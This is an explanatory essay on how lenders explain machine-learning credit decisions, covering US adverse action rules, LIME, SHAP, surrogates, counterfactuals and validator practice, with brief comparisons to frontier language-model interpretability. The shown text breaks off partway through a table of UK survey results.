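# What credit-scoring explainability can and cannot teach the interpretability of frontier AI models

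## Credit decisions, the reasons lenders owe, and the two kinds of model

Credit scoring uses a person's financial record to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. For decades lenders did this with simple formulas that a clerk could read line by line. Many now use machine learning, in which a computer fits a far more complicated formula to past data, and they need separate methods to work out why such a model rejected a particular applicant. In finance this work is usually called explainability. Researchers who study large AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, face a related problem. They want to know how a network of billions of numbers produces text, and they tend to call this work interpretability.

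Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study of US credit-card applicants carried out with the research organisation FinRegLab, argue that existing regulation forced financial firms to settle questions about transparent models sooner than firms elsewhere. They add that the answers accepted in consumer credit may shape those in other sectors. It is less obvious that other sectors should follow, because a loan model and a chatbot are very different.

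### From a prediction to a decision

A credit model takes one row of data about an applicant and returns a probability of default. Each column in the row is an input variable, such as credit-card utilisation, the share of the card limit that the applicant has already borrowed. Blattner and Spiess counted a person as defaulting if, within 24 months of opening a new card, they had a severe delinquency on any credit card, went bankrupt, or had a card debt written off by the lender. In their test data, about 15% of the people with a known outcome defaulted.

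About a third of the people in that data had no known outcome, mostly because a lender had turned them down. Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An explanation of a rejection therefore describes the model, and it can be accurate even if the model was wrong about the applicant.

The lender turns the probability into a decision by setting an approval threshold. Blattner and Spiess treated anyone with a predicted probability of default above 10% as rejected, which left an average predicted default rate of about 3% among the approved. The threshold is a business choice, and a lender that raises it to 12% will approve more people without changing the model. Lenders also apply rules outside the model, such as automatically refusing anyone with a bankruptcy on file.

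The traditional credit model is the scorecard, which assigns points for each input variable and adds them up. For example, a hypothetical lender might use three variables, where more points mean lower risk and an applicant needs 120 points for approval.

| Input variable | Points earned | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent delinquency (late payments) | 35 | 80 | 45 |
| Utilisation | 35 | 60 | 25 |
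| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 180 | 75 |

This applicant falls 15 points short. The points earned are the same on every line, so the lender has to rank the reasons by points lost, which puts late payments first, utilisation second, and length of history a distant third. The table also shows what would change the decision. Regaining 15 of the 25 points lost on utilisation would bring the applicant up to the cutoff, but regaining all 5 points lost on history would not. The lender needs no extra method to work this out, because the arithmetic that produced the decision also explains it.

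### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. According to the Senate report on the amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the duty was meant to make creditors less inclined to discriminate, because they would know they had to explain their decisions, and to show rejected applicants where their credit standing was deficient.

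Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation's notice requirements and official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender that rejects a completed application has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant", and lenders normally give no more than that.

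Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment looks odd to the applicant (the commentary's example is the age of a car). But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

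An explanation measures each variable against a reference, called the baseline. Counting points lost from the maximum, as in the invented scorecard, makes a perfect record the baseline. The CFPB's commentary describes two others: the average points on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the minimum passing score, and the same average for all applicants. A lender may use another method if the results are substantially similar.

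The choice of reference point can change the reasons. Suppose that applicants who barely passed the invented scorecard averaged 45 points on delinquency, 50 on utilisation and 28 on history. Compared with them, the rejected applicant is 10 points short on delinquency, 15 short on utilisation and 7 ahead on history. Utilisation is now the leading reason, and length of history is not a reason. Both rankings are arithmetically correct for the same model, applicant and decision, but they measure the applicant against different reference points. A lender that measured from the maximum would have to check whether its reasons were similar enough to satisfy the rule.

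Lenders still owe applicants reasons, but much of the law around this duty has changed recently. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on adverse action notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025. One concerned complex algorithms and, according to Blattner and Spiess, reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any method that explains a model by approximating it. In April 2026 the agency removed from Regulation B the test for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects. That change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB's own overview, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no change to the reasons that lenders owe applicants. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to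 disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A list of data is easier to produce than a list of reasons, because the lender does not have to work out which items mattered.

### Who reads an explanation

Applicants are only one of three audiences for an explanation. They need a local explanation, meaning an account of one output, so that they can dispute an error in their file or change their behaviour and apply again. If the notice names the wrong variable, an applicant may spend a year paying down the wrong debt. Applicants can't easily spot the mistake because they see only the notice.

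A model validator is a person or team, separate from the developers, who tests whether a bank may rely on a model. Supervisors issue guidance on this work, most recently the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validators care more about the model's general behaviour than about any one applicant, so they use global explanations, which cover a whole portfolio. They look for relationships that make no sense. Blattner and Spiess write that, in practice, a developer has to show that each relationship in an underwriting model has an intuitive and defensible connection with the likelihood of default. A validator who finds that the model rewards missing data, for instance, can send the model back to its developers. Unlike the applicant, the validator has access to the model and can test an explanation by changing the inputs and running the model again.

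Regulators use explanations to check whether the lender is complying with the rules. They may compare the reasons in a batch of notices with the lender's records, or examine whether a model puts some group at a disadvantage. They depend heavily on the lender's documentation, so a misleading explanation can lead them to the wrong conclusion even if nobody at the lender intended it.

Few of these readers are specialists in machine learning. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a review written partly by staff of software vendors and the lender Discover Financial Services, lists consumers, validators, auditors and lawyers among the less technical audiences. It distinguishes two ways of serving them. A lender can build a model that people can read directly, or it can train any kind of model and then use a separate method to explain its outputs, which is called post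 hoc explanation.

### Why larger models are harder to read

Post hoc methods matter particularly because of two kinds of model, boosted tree ensembles and neural networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests (is utilisation above 60%? was there a late payment in the past year?) that ends in a number. Boosting software builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their numbers. A neural network passes the input variables through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and applies a fixed non-linear function, so the later layers work on mixtures of mixtures of the input variables.

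Anyone with access can inspect every number in such a model, but the numbers do not correspond to reasons, mainly because of interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a model predicts a 4% chance of default for an applicant with neither high utilisation nor a recent late payment. High utilisation alone raises the prediction to 6%, a late payment alone raises it to 8%, and the two together raise it to 16%. At a threshold of 10%, the applicant with both problems is rejected, and fixing either one would have been enough for approval. Of the 12 percentage points between 4% and 16%, utilisation accounts for 2 on its own and the late payment for 4. The other 6 arise only when both are present. A scorecard that adds points has no such remainder. When a model does have one, any attribution (a number that assigns part of the output to each variable) requires a rule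 for handling it, and the widely used methods LIME and SHAP use different rules.

The number of variables makes this worse. Blattner and Spiess built two simpler models on 44 input variables and two complex ones, a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network, on all 652 available. The complex models predicted default better, which is why lenders tolerate them. But many of the 652 variables overlap. Where a traditional model might use past mortgage delinquency as one variable, a machine learning model may use delinquencies of 30, 60 and 90 days as separate variables and give each a small weight. No single variable then looks important, although the applicant's mortgage history as a whole may have determined the decision.

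Lenders therefore identify the variables that drove the prediction, then map them to reason codes, the short standard phrases that appear on the notice. The mapping can help by grouping scattered variables into something a person would recognise. It can also hide a good deal, and Blattner and Spiess ask how much information is lost when a lender compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 variables into four codes. Lenders grouped variables for simpler models too, but the compression is much greater for complex ones.

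### Language models

A large language model is also a neural network, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer updates the numbers for each token, partly with information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's internal activity.

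Unlike a language model, a loan model has one job, and the lender can specify in advance what it should do. A language model may write software and then summarise a contract, so an explanation that held up on one task may fail on the next.

The other difference is that a language model has no fixed list of meaningful input variables. Column 12 in a loan file has the same meaning for every applicant, while the twelfth token of a text may be "not" in one case and part of a surname in another. Attributing an output to particular tokens is sometimes useful, but it often leaves out what people want to know. If a model refuses to answer a chemistry question, learning that the name of a compound mattered helps only a little. It would help more to know whether the model treated the request as dangerous, and the evidence for that lies in its internal activity. Researchers therefore search for learned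 features, which are patterns in that activity that an interpretability method isolates and labels. A lender can start by asking which named columns counted, but an interpretability researcher must first find the features and then name them, and can go wrong at either step.

The audience for explanations also differs. Chatbot users are not sent a notice of principal reasons. The people who most need to understand a frontier model are its developers and outside auditors, who have to judge whether it is safe to rely on. Their position most closely resembles that of the bank validator.

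### Three ways an explanation can fail

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Blattner and Spiess call a closely related property fidelity. An unfaithful explanation may sound sensible to an applicant or a validator but name variables that had little effect on the output.

An explanation is unstable if it changes when someone reruns the method or retrains the model, even though the prediction hardly changes. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* gives the example of a lender that updates its model with new data and gets a different explanation for the same consumer.

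Manipulability means that someone can make an explanation look harmless without changing the model's decisions. A lender that wanted to hide its use of a forbidden variable would have reason to do this.

These failures can occur separately. A method that always gave the first column in the file as the reason would be completely stable and almost always wrong. Two methods may also disatgree without either being badly mistaken, for example when they pick different variables from a group that rise and fall together. Blattner and Spiess similarly point out that nobody should want a good tool to agree with one that picks variables at random.

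Researchers have found evidence of all three failures in the kinds of methods lenders use. Some of this evidence is mathematical and applies to any method that divides an output among its causes, while some depends on the behavior of one software package or on features of tabular data. Language models are larger than loan models and lack named inputs, but researchers can also test them by altering their internal activity directly, which has no counterpart in a scorecard. Which findings about loan-model explanations also hold for large neural networks?

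## How LIME, SHAP and surrogate models explain a loan decision

LIME and SHAP both run the loan model on altered versions of an applicant's file and record how the predicted risk changes. They differ in how they alter the file and how they use the results.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case.

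The public software has a version for tables of data such as loan files. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe its default settings, which work as follows:

1. The software divides the range of each input variable into four bins, so that a quarter of the applicants in a reference data set fall into each.
2. It creates 5,000 altered copies of the applicant. For every variable in every copy, it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from inside it.
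3. It runs the loan model on each copy and records the predicted risk.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy shares more bins with the real applicant.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results. Each variable enters this model as a yes-or-no question: is the copy in the same bin as the applicant?

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In a typical line of output, utilisation between 45% and 75% might lower the predicted risk by 5 percentage points.

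Ribeiro and colleagues write the general method as an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = the model g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

In this formula x is the applicant, f is the loan model, and G is a family of simple models such as linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f on the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the copies z, and z′ is the yes-or-no version of a copy. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the applicant, at a rate set by the width σ. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues define it to allow at most K nonzero coefficients, and the software chooses those K variables with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. A lender that wanted four reasons could set K to 4.

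To apply the formula, the user has to decide how to alter the file, how many copies to make, how to measure distance, how large to make σ, how many variables to keep, and which family of simple models to use. The default way of altering a file draws each variable separately, so when variables are correlated it can produce applicants who could not exist, such as one with three accounts 90 days late and none 30 days late.

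The default width is larger than the word "local" suggests. At the value Garreau and von Luxburg give, a copy that shares none of the applicant's bins still gets about half the weight of one that shares all of them. The default width grows with the number of variables, so this holds however many the model has.

### How the width changes the answer

To see why the width matters, suppose a model with one variable predicts a 10% risk of default below 80% utilisation and 30% at 80% or above. The applicant is at 70%.

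If we fit a straight line to copies spread evenly between 65% and 75% utilisation, every copy has a risk of 10%, so the slope is zero and utilisation appears not to matter. If we spread the copies between 50% and 90%, a quarter of them land above the step, and the line rises by about 0.56 percentage points of risk for each point of utilisation. If we spread them between 40% and 100%, the slope falls to about 0.44. The lines fitted over these wider ranges also get the applicant's own risk wrong. The line for 50% to 90% gives the applicant a risk of 15%, while the model predicts 10%.

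The default binning gives a different answer again. Suppose the applicant's bin runs from 45% to 75% utilisation, and copies drawn from it have an average risk of 10%. The other three bins average 15.3%, with the bin above at 26%. LIME would therefore estimate that utilisation between 45% and 75% lowers the risk by 5.3 points.

So the same model and applicant can yield a zero, positive or negative coefficient, and each is correct for a slightly different question. The applicant can't learn the most useful fact, that risk triples at 80%, from any of them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows the same effect on a smooth curve, where some lines fitted around a single point rose and others fell, depending on the range they were fitted over.

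LIME works better on simpler models. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough copies, its coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, and that it ignores variables the model does not use. But they found misleading artefacts when the model divides its inputs into regions, as decision trees do. This is a concern for lenders because their boosted ensembles are made of such trees. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear near the applicant. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing that figure to the user.

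### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the variables

LIME describes how the model behaves for inputs close to an applicant's. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline prediction among the input variables. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the method of division from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share a team's winnings among its players.

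Suppose an invented applicant has a recent delinquency (D), high utilisation (U) and a short credit history (L). The baseline is a reference applicant with none of these problems, whose predicted risk is 5%. We can swap the applicant's values into the reference file, one at a time or in combination, and run the model on each version.

| Applicant's values used | None | U | D | L | U, D | U, L | D, L | All |
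|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk (%) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 27 | 10 | 17 | 30 |

The gap to explain is 25 points. The share we attribute to utilisation depends on when we swap it in. Swapping it in first raises the risk from 5% to 9%, or by 4 points, while swapping it in after delinquency raises the risk from 15% to 27%, or by 12 points. Shapley's solution averages utilisation's contribution over every possible order.

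| Order of swapping | D adds | U adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, U, L | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| D, L, U | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| U, D, L | 18 | 4 | 3 |
| U, L, D | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| L, D, U | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| L, U, D | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 14.8 | 8.3 | 1.8 |

The averages add up to 25, apart from rounding. The general formula for a variable i among M variables is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

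The sum runs over every set S of the other variables. |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those variables take the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when variable i is added to S.

### Why the axioms leave only one division

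Lundberg and Lee justify this formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline prediction and the attributions add up to the applicant's prediction. Missingness means that a variable absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before to every set of other variables, its attribution does not fall. They cite a 1985 proof by the economist Peyton Young that only Shapley values meet conditions of this kind.

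Young's proof also used symmetry, which requires equal attributions for two variables that add the same amount to every set. Lundberg and Lee call this condition redundant in their setting, but it is needed to rule out a method that always swaps in delinquency, then utilisation, then history. That method would satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and in the example it would return 10, 12 and 3.

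The example also shows why only one answer meets the full set of conditions. We can split the 25 points by the combination of variables that produces them. Delinquency alone adds 10, utilisation alone adds 4 and history alone adds 1. Delinquency and utilisation together add 22, which is 8 more than they add separately. Delinquency and history together add 1 more than they add separately, utilisation and history together add nothing extra, and the last point appears only when all three are present.

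Any game splits into such pieces in exactly one way. The variables involved in a piece are interchangeable, so symmetry requires that each gets an equal share, and the variables not involved get nothing. Delinquency therefore receives its own 10 points, half of the 8, half of the 1 point it shares with history, and a third of the final point, for a total of 14.8. Shapley assumed that the results for separate pieces could be added, and Young showed that consistency could replace that assumption.

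In the earlier case of high utilisation and a late payment, SHAP therefore splits the 6 leftover points from their interaction evenly, so utilisation gets 5 points in total and the late payment gets 7.

Equal sharing seems natural to many people, at least in simple cases. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. But fever and cough played identical roles in that tree, so the result is little evidence of how people would divide the points when one variable matters much more than the other.

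The uniqueness proof holds for a given game, meaning a fixed list of predictions for every combination of variables. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which is the value a variable takes when it is "absent", and a different baseline produces a different game with its own unique answer.

### Computing SHAP values for a real model

Three variables required eight runs of the model, and each further variable doubles the number. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo judge the exact calculation feasible for up to about 20 variables, which takes about a million runs. The complex models that Blattner and Spiess built have 652 variables, which would require about 10¹⁹⁶ runs.

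KernelSHAP gets around this by turning the problem into a regression that looks much like LIME. The software samples some of the combinations, fills in the absent variables from background data, runs the model, and fits a linear model in which each variable is either present or absent. What separates it from LIME is the weight it gives to a combination with s of the M variables present:

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

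C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten variables, a combination with one variable present, or all but one, gets 70 times the weight of one with five. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the applicant, whereas KernelSHAP also gives a high weight to copies that resemble the baseline. Both kinds of copy show the effect of a single variable with little interference from changes in the others.

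The formula gives infinite weight to the combinations with no variables and with all of them, so in practice the software forces the linear model to match the predictions for the baseline and the applicant. Under that constraint, a regression on the invented game returns exactly 14.8, 8.3 and 1.8. An ordinary regression on the eight risks, without the constraint, gives similar values of 14.75, 8.25 and 1.75, but its linear model predicts a risk of 27.25% for the applicant, while the original model predicts 30%.

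LIME's attributions also need not add up to the prediction, as Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values. KernelSHAP's attributions do add up to the prediction, but when it samples only some of the combinations, they are still estimates and can change from run to run.

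Lundberg and colleagues designed TreeSHAP for models built from decision trees, where it needs no sampling. Suppose a tree first tests whether utilisation is above 60%, as it was for 30% of applicants in the training data. TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch for combinations of features that include utilisation, and for the other combinations it averages the results from both branches, giving the above-60% branch a weight of 30% and the other branch 70%.

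Doing this separately for every combination would still take far too long. TreeSHAP instead goes down each tree once, and at every branch it records what proportion of the combinations of each size would arrive there. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. It then adds up the results for all the trees. In the running time, this replaces a factor of 2 to the power of the number of variables with the square of the tree's depth. For 100 variables and trees of depth 10, a factor of about 10³⁰ becomes 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds, which is fast enough for a lender to run it for every rejected applicant.

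Lenders also have to choose the scale on which to explain a prediction. Credit models often add up log odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default, and Nair and colleagues prefer that scale. If we convert the invented game to log odds, the shares of the gap hardly change. Delinquency's share goes from 59% to 60%, and utilisation's from 33% to 32%. But their joint effect falls from about 36% of their combined effect (8 of 22 points) to about 6%. A validator looking for interactions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the scale.

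### What a SHAP value does not measure

For a linear model with independent inputs, a variable's SHAP value equals its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. This is easily mistaken for the effect of changing the variable, but an applicant with exactly average utilisation gets a SHAP value of zero for it, even if the model relies on utilisation more than on any other variable. LIME without the binning step would report something close to the coefficient itself.

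LIME and SHAP describe the model, not the borrowers. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the underlying data, for example about what makes hotel guests satisfied. In their own simulations, with known true effects, the explanations were often wrong even about the direction of an effect. A lender would make the same error if it told applicants that a variable with a large SHAP value causes default.

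To see how much each variable matters across the whole portfolio, a validator can average its absolute SHAP values over many applicants. Lundberg and colleagues recommend this over counting how often the trees split on a variable or adding up how much those splits improve the fit, two measures that come with popular tree software. They showed that both measures can fall when a model changes to rely more on a variable.

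### Small models that imitate the whole model

LIME builds a new surrogate model for each applicant, whereas a global surrogate is a single model, usually a small decision tree, that imitates the loan model for all applicants. The approach dates from the 1990s, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik designed TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts trees from neural networks. *Concept Tree* (2019), which builds on TREPAN, describes how a company would use the original model to make decisions and the tree to explain them.

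Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved on the basic method. Few real cases reach the lower branches of a tree, so ordinary training has little data there. Their algorithm generates new cases that would reach the branch in question, runs the original model on them, and uses the outputs to choose the next split. They measured fidelity, the tree's agreement with the original model's outputs on cases held back from training. On six medical classification tasks, the trees scored between 0.84 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement.

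A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and be wrong about many rejected applicants. Suppose a model rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that approved everyone would agree with the model in 90% of cases. A surrogate that agreed in 95% of cases could be wrong about 50 of the 100 rejected applicants, who are the people owed an explanation.

Such errors are entirely avoidable. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any boosted ensemble into a single tree that makes identical predictions. But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. They also showed that checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

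### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for an altered file x′ that minimises:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the prediction the applicant would need, and d is the distance between the real file and the altered one. The software raises λ until the prediction for the altered file is close enough to y′.

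The choice of distance strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, they searched for the smallest change that would raise the prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, the search returned an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. When they divided each change by how much the variable typically varies among students, the search returned an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged.

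Counterfactuals depend on the approval threshold, unlike SHAP values. Suppose the lender in the invented game rejects anyone with a risk above 10%. Removing the delinquency alone would lower the applicant's risk from 30% to 10%, just enough for approval, while fixing utilisation alone would lower it only to 17%. If the threshold were 20%, either change would be enough. The SHAP values are the same at both thresholds. They also understate the effect of each change on its own. Fixing utilisation removes 13 points of risk, but its attribution is only 8.3 because SHAP assigns half of its joint effect with delinquency to delinquency.

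However, a counterfactual is a poor substitute for the reasons on a US notice. With the 20% threshold, a lender could truthfully tell the applicant that lower utilisation would have been enough for approval, and never mention the delinquency that contributed most to the risk.

### From attributions to reason codes

Nair and colleagues describe how a lender can derive the reasons on an adverse action notice from a model. The lender picks a reference applicant who would be approved, calculates the gap in log odds between that applicant and the denied one, and divides it using Shapley values, as in the invented game. They decide against LIME because the two applicants may be far apart, and a line fitted around one may be badly wrong at the other.

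The test used simulated credit-card data with ten input variables, combined into five groups. The lender in the example rejects anyone with a risk above 25%. One applicant had a risk of 86%, compared with 1.6% for the reference, and the procedure divided the gap as follows.

| Group | Attribution (log odds) | Rank by signed value | Rank by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts | 4.476 | 1 | 1 |
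| Age of credit history | 1.785 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Utilisation | −0.018 | 4 | 4 |
| Balance | −0.328 | 5 | 3 |

Ranking by absolute value puts balance third, so a notice listing three reasons would include it. But the minus sign means this applicant's balance lowered the predicted risk compared with the reference. An applicant who read "balances too high" and paid off debt might then get a higher predicted risk from this model.

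For a notice, a lender should therefore rank features by signed value and stop when the values are no longer positive, even if that leaves only two reasons. Software that always lists four reasons will sometimes include features that helped the applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) also treats the largest positive value as the leading candidate reason. This assumes that a higher score means more risk. If a higher score means a safer borrower, the reasons for rejection are the most negative values.

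Absolute values are still the right choice for a validator's overview. A variable that raises the predicted risk for half the applicants and lowers it for the rest could have a signed average near zero even if it is one of the most important in the model.

Sudjianto and Burakov point out that adding up the SHAP values of several delinquency variables generally doesn't give the value that the group would get if the calculation treated it as one variable. In the example from Nair and colleagues, the separate values of the two balance variables add up to −0.173, but the group's value was −0.328.

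The difference arises because SHAP divides a joint effect equally among the variables that produce it. Suppose 6 points of risk arise only when an applicant has high utilisation, an account 30 days late and an account 60 days late. If the lender treats the three variables separately, each gets 2 points, so delinquency gets 4 in total and utilisation gets 2. If the lender groups the two delinquency variables first, delinquency and utilisation get 3 points each. A lender that splits a concept into more variables can therefore move it up the list of reasons without changing any prediction. TreeSHAP software normally gives values for single variables, so a lender that wants group values has to calculate them separately.

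The last step is to word the reason on the notice, and even a clear leading reason may fit more than one phrase. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and utilisation as one group, because the first two determine the third. A large positive value for that group could reflect a high balance, a low limit or both, and the value does not show which belongs on the notice. The difference matters to applicants because they can pay down a balance, but only the card issuer can raise a limit.

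## Official guidance and surveys: how lenders and validators adopted these methods

US bank supervisors told lenders to understand their credit models nearly two decades before LIME and SHAP existed. In a bulletin to the chief executives of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997) told management to "understand the credit scoring models thoroughly", use them only for their intended purpose, and revalidate them regularly. Its examiners had found banks applying models to products and regions they had not been developed for, overriding the scores too often, and leaving the monitoring to poorly trained staff.

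The bulletin treats "score cards" as another name for credit scoring models. A bank with a scorecard could follow the instruction by reading the points. That became much harder when lenders moved to models that nobody could read. By then, supervisors had also become more specific about what understanding a model involves.

### What a validator has to establish

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. For the next 15 years it shaped how large US banks tested their models. Of the tests it describes, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis matter most for explanations.

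A model is conceptually sound if its design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. With a scorecard, a validator can judge much of this from the points. Suppose an applicant earns 60 points for utilisation below 20%, then 50, 35 and 20 points in successively higher bands. A banker would expect points to fall as utilisation rises. If the highest band earned 45 points instead of 20, the validator would ask the developers why applicants who had nearly exhausted their credit scored better than those who had used half of it. The cause might be a data error or a handful of unusual customers.

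Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened later. The table shows an invented example for 10,000 approved credit cards.

| Predicted risk | Accounts | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 6,000 | 60 | 63 |
| 2% to 5% | 3,000 | 105 | 102 |
| 5% to 10% | 1,000 | 75 | 118 |

The model predicts defaults well in the two safer groups, but the riskiest group had 57% more defaults than the model predicted. A validator would probably ask the developers to recalibrate the model or ask the lender to lower its approval threshold.

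Explanations are supposed to fill two gaps in this kind of test. First, the bank wants to use the model now, but a full comparison takes two years if a default can occur at any time in the 24 months after a card is opened, as in the study by Blattner and Spiess. Developers can test a new model on old data, but that does not show how it will behave if conditions change. Second, the table has no row above 10%, because the lender rejected those applicants. Without their outcomes, a validator has to rely mainly on whether the model's reasoning looks sound.

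Supervisors also cared about who checks a model. SR 11-7 called for effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and their pay does not depend on approving the model. They also need enough technical skill to find the flaws and enough authority that the bank acts on what they find.

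### Why validators turned to SHAP and LIME

Suppose a bank replaces its scorecard with a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, each with eight end points. The new model contains 7,000 yes-or-no tests. Utilisation may appear in several hundred of them, usually in combination with other variables, so the validator cannot read its effect from a column of points as they could with the scorecard.

Validators can use SHAP values to review a model much as they would use the points on a scorecard. They can calculate the values for several thousand applicants and plot each person's SHAP value for utilisation against their actual utilisation. If the SHAP values rise steadily, the model seems to treat higher utilisation as riskier, as a banker would expect. If they fall at the highest levels of utilisation, the validator can ask the developers why, as with a scorecard. However, the plot depends on the choice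 of baseline and on SHAP's rule for dividing joint effects, while the points on a scorecard are the model itself.

These methods produce one number per input variable, which also suited the adverse action notice, where the lender needs a short ranked list. The compliance team and the validator could therefore use the same calculation.

LIME and KernelSHAP also work on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs. A bank can therefore use them on a model from a vendor that will not reveal its code, and can keep one procedure when its developers switch from trees to neural networks. Both methods became available as free software soon after publication, so a validator could try them without a budget or a new supplier. Companies then built commercial products for the same purpose, and FinRegLab recruited seven of these companies for the tool tests it ran with Blattner and Spiess.

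LIME and SHAP also fitted validators' existing habits. SR 11-7 already recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a validator makes small changes to a model's inputs and checks that the outputs change by a reasonable amount. Both methods do this on a much larger scale and summarise the results.

However, this convenience can weaken effective challenge. Suppose the developers submit a SHAP plot with a sensible slope, and the validator reruns the same package on the same model and gets the same plot. This confirms only that the developers ran the software correctly. If the method misrepresents the model, both teams will be misled in the same way, even if they are organisationally independent.

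US regulators did not know how widely banks were using these methods. In March 2021, five federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the CFPB, published a request for information on AI in finance. The agencies asked how common post hoc methods were, how institutions used them to help evaluate conceptual soundness, and what limitations they had.

### What the surveys found

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, collected responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Three-quarters of the firms (about 88) used AI, and 81% of those used some method of explaining their models.

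| Explainability method | Share of firms using AI | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 81% | 72 |
| Feature importance | 72% | 64 |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 64% | 57 |

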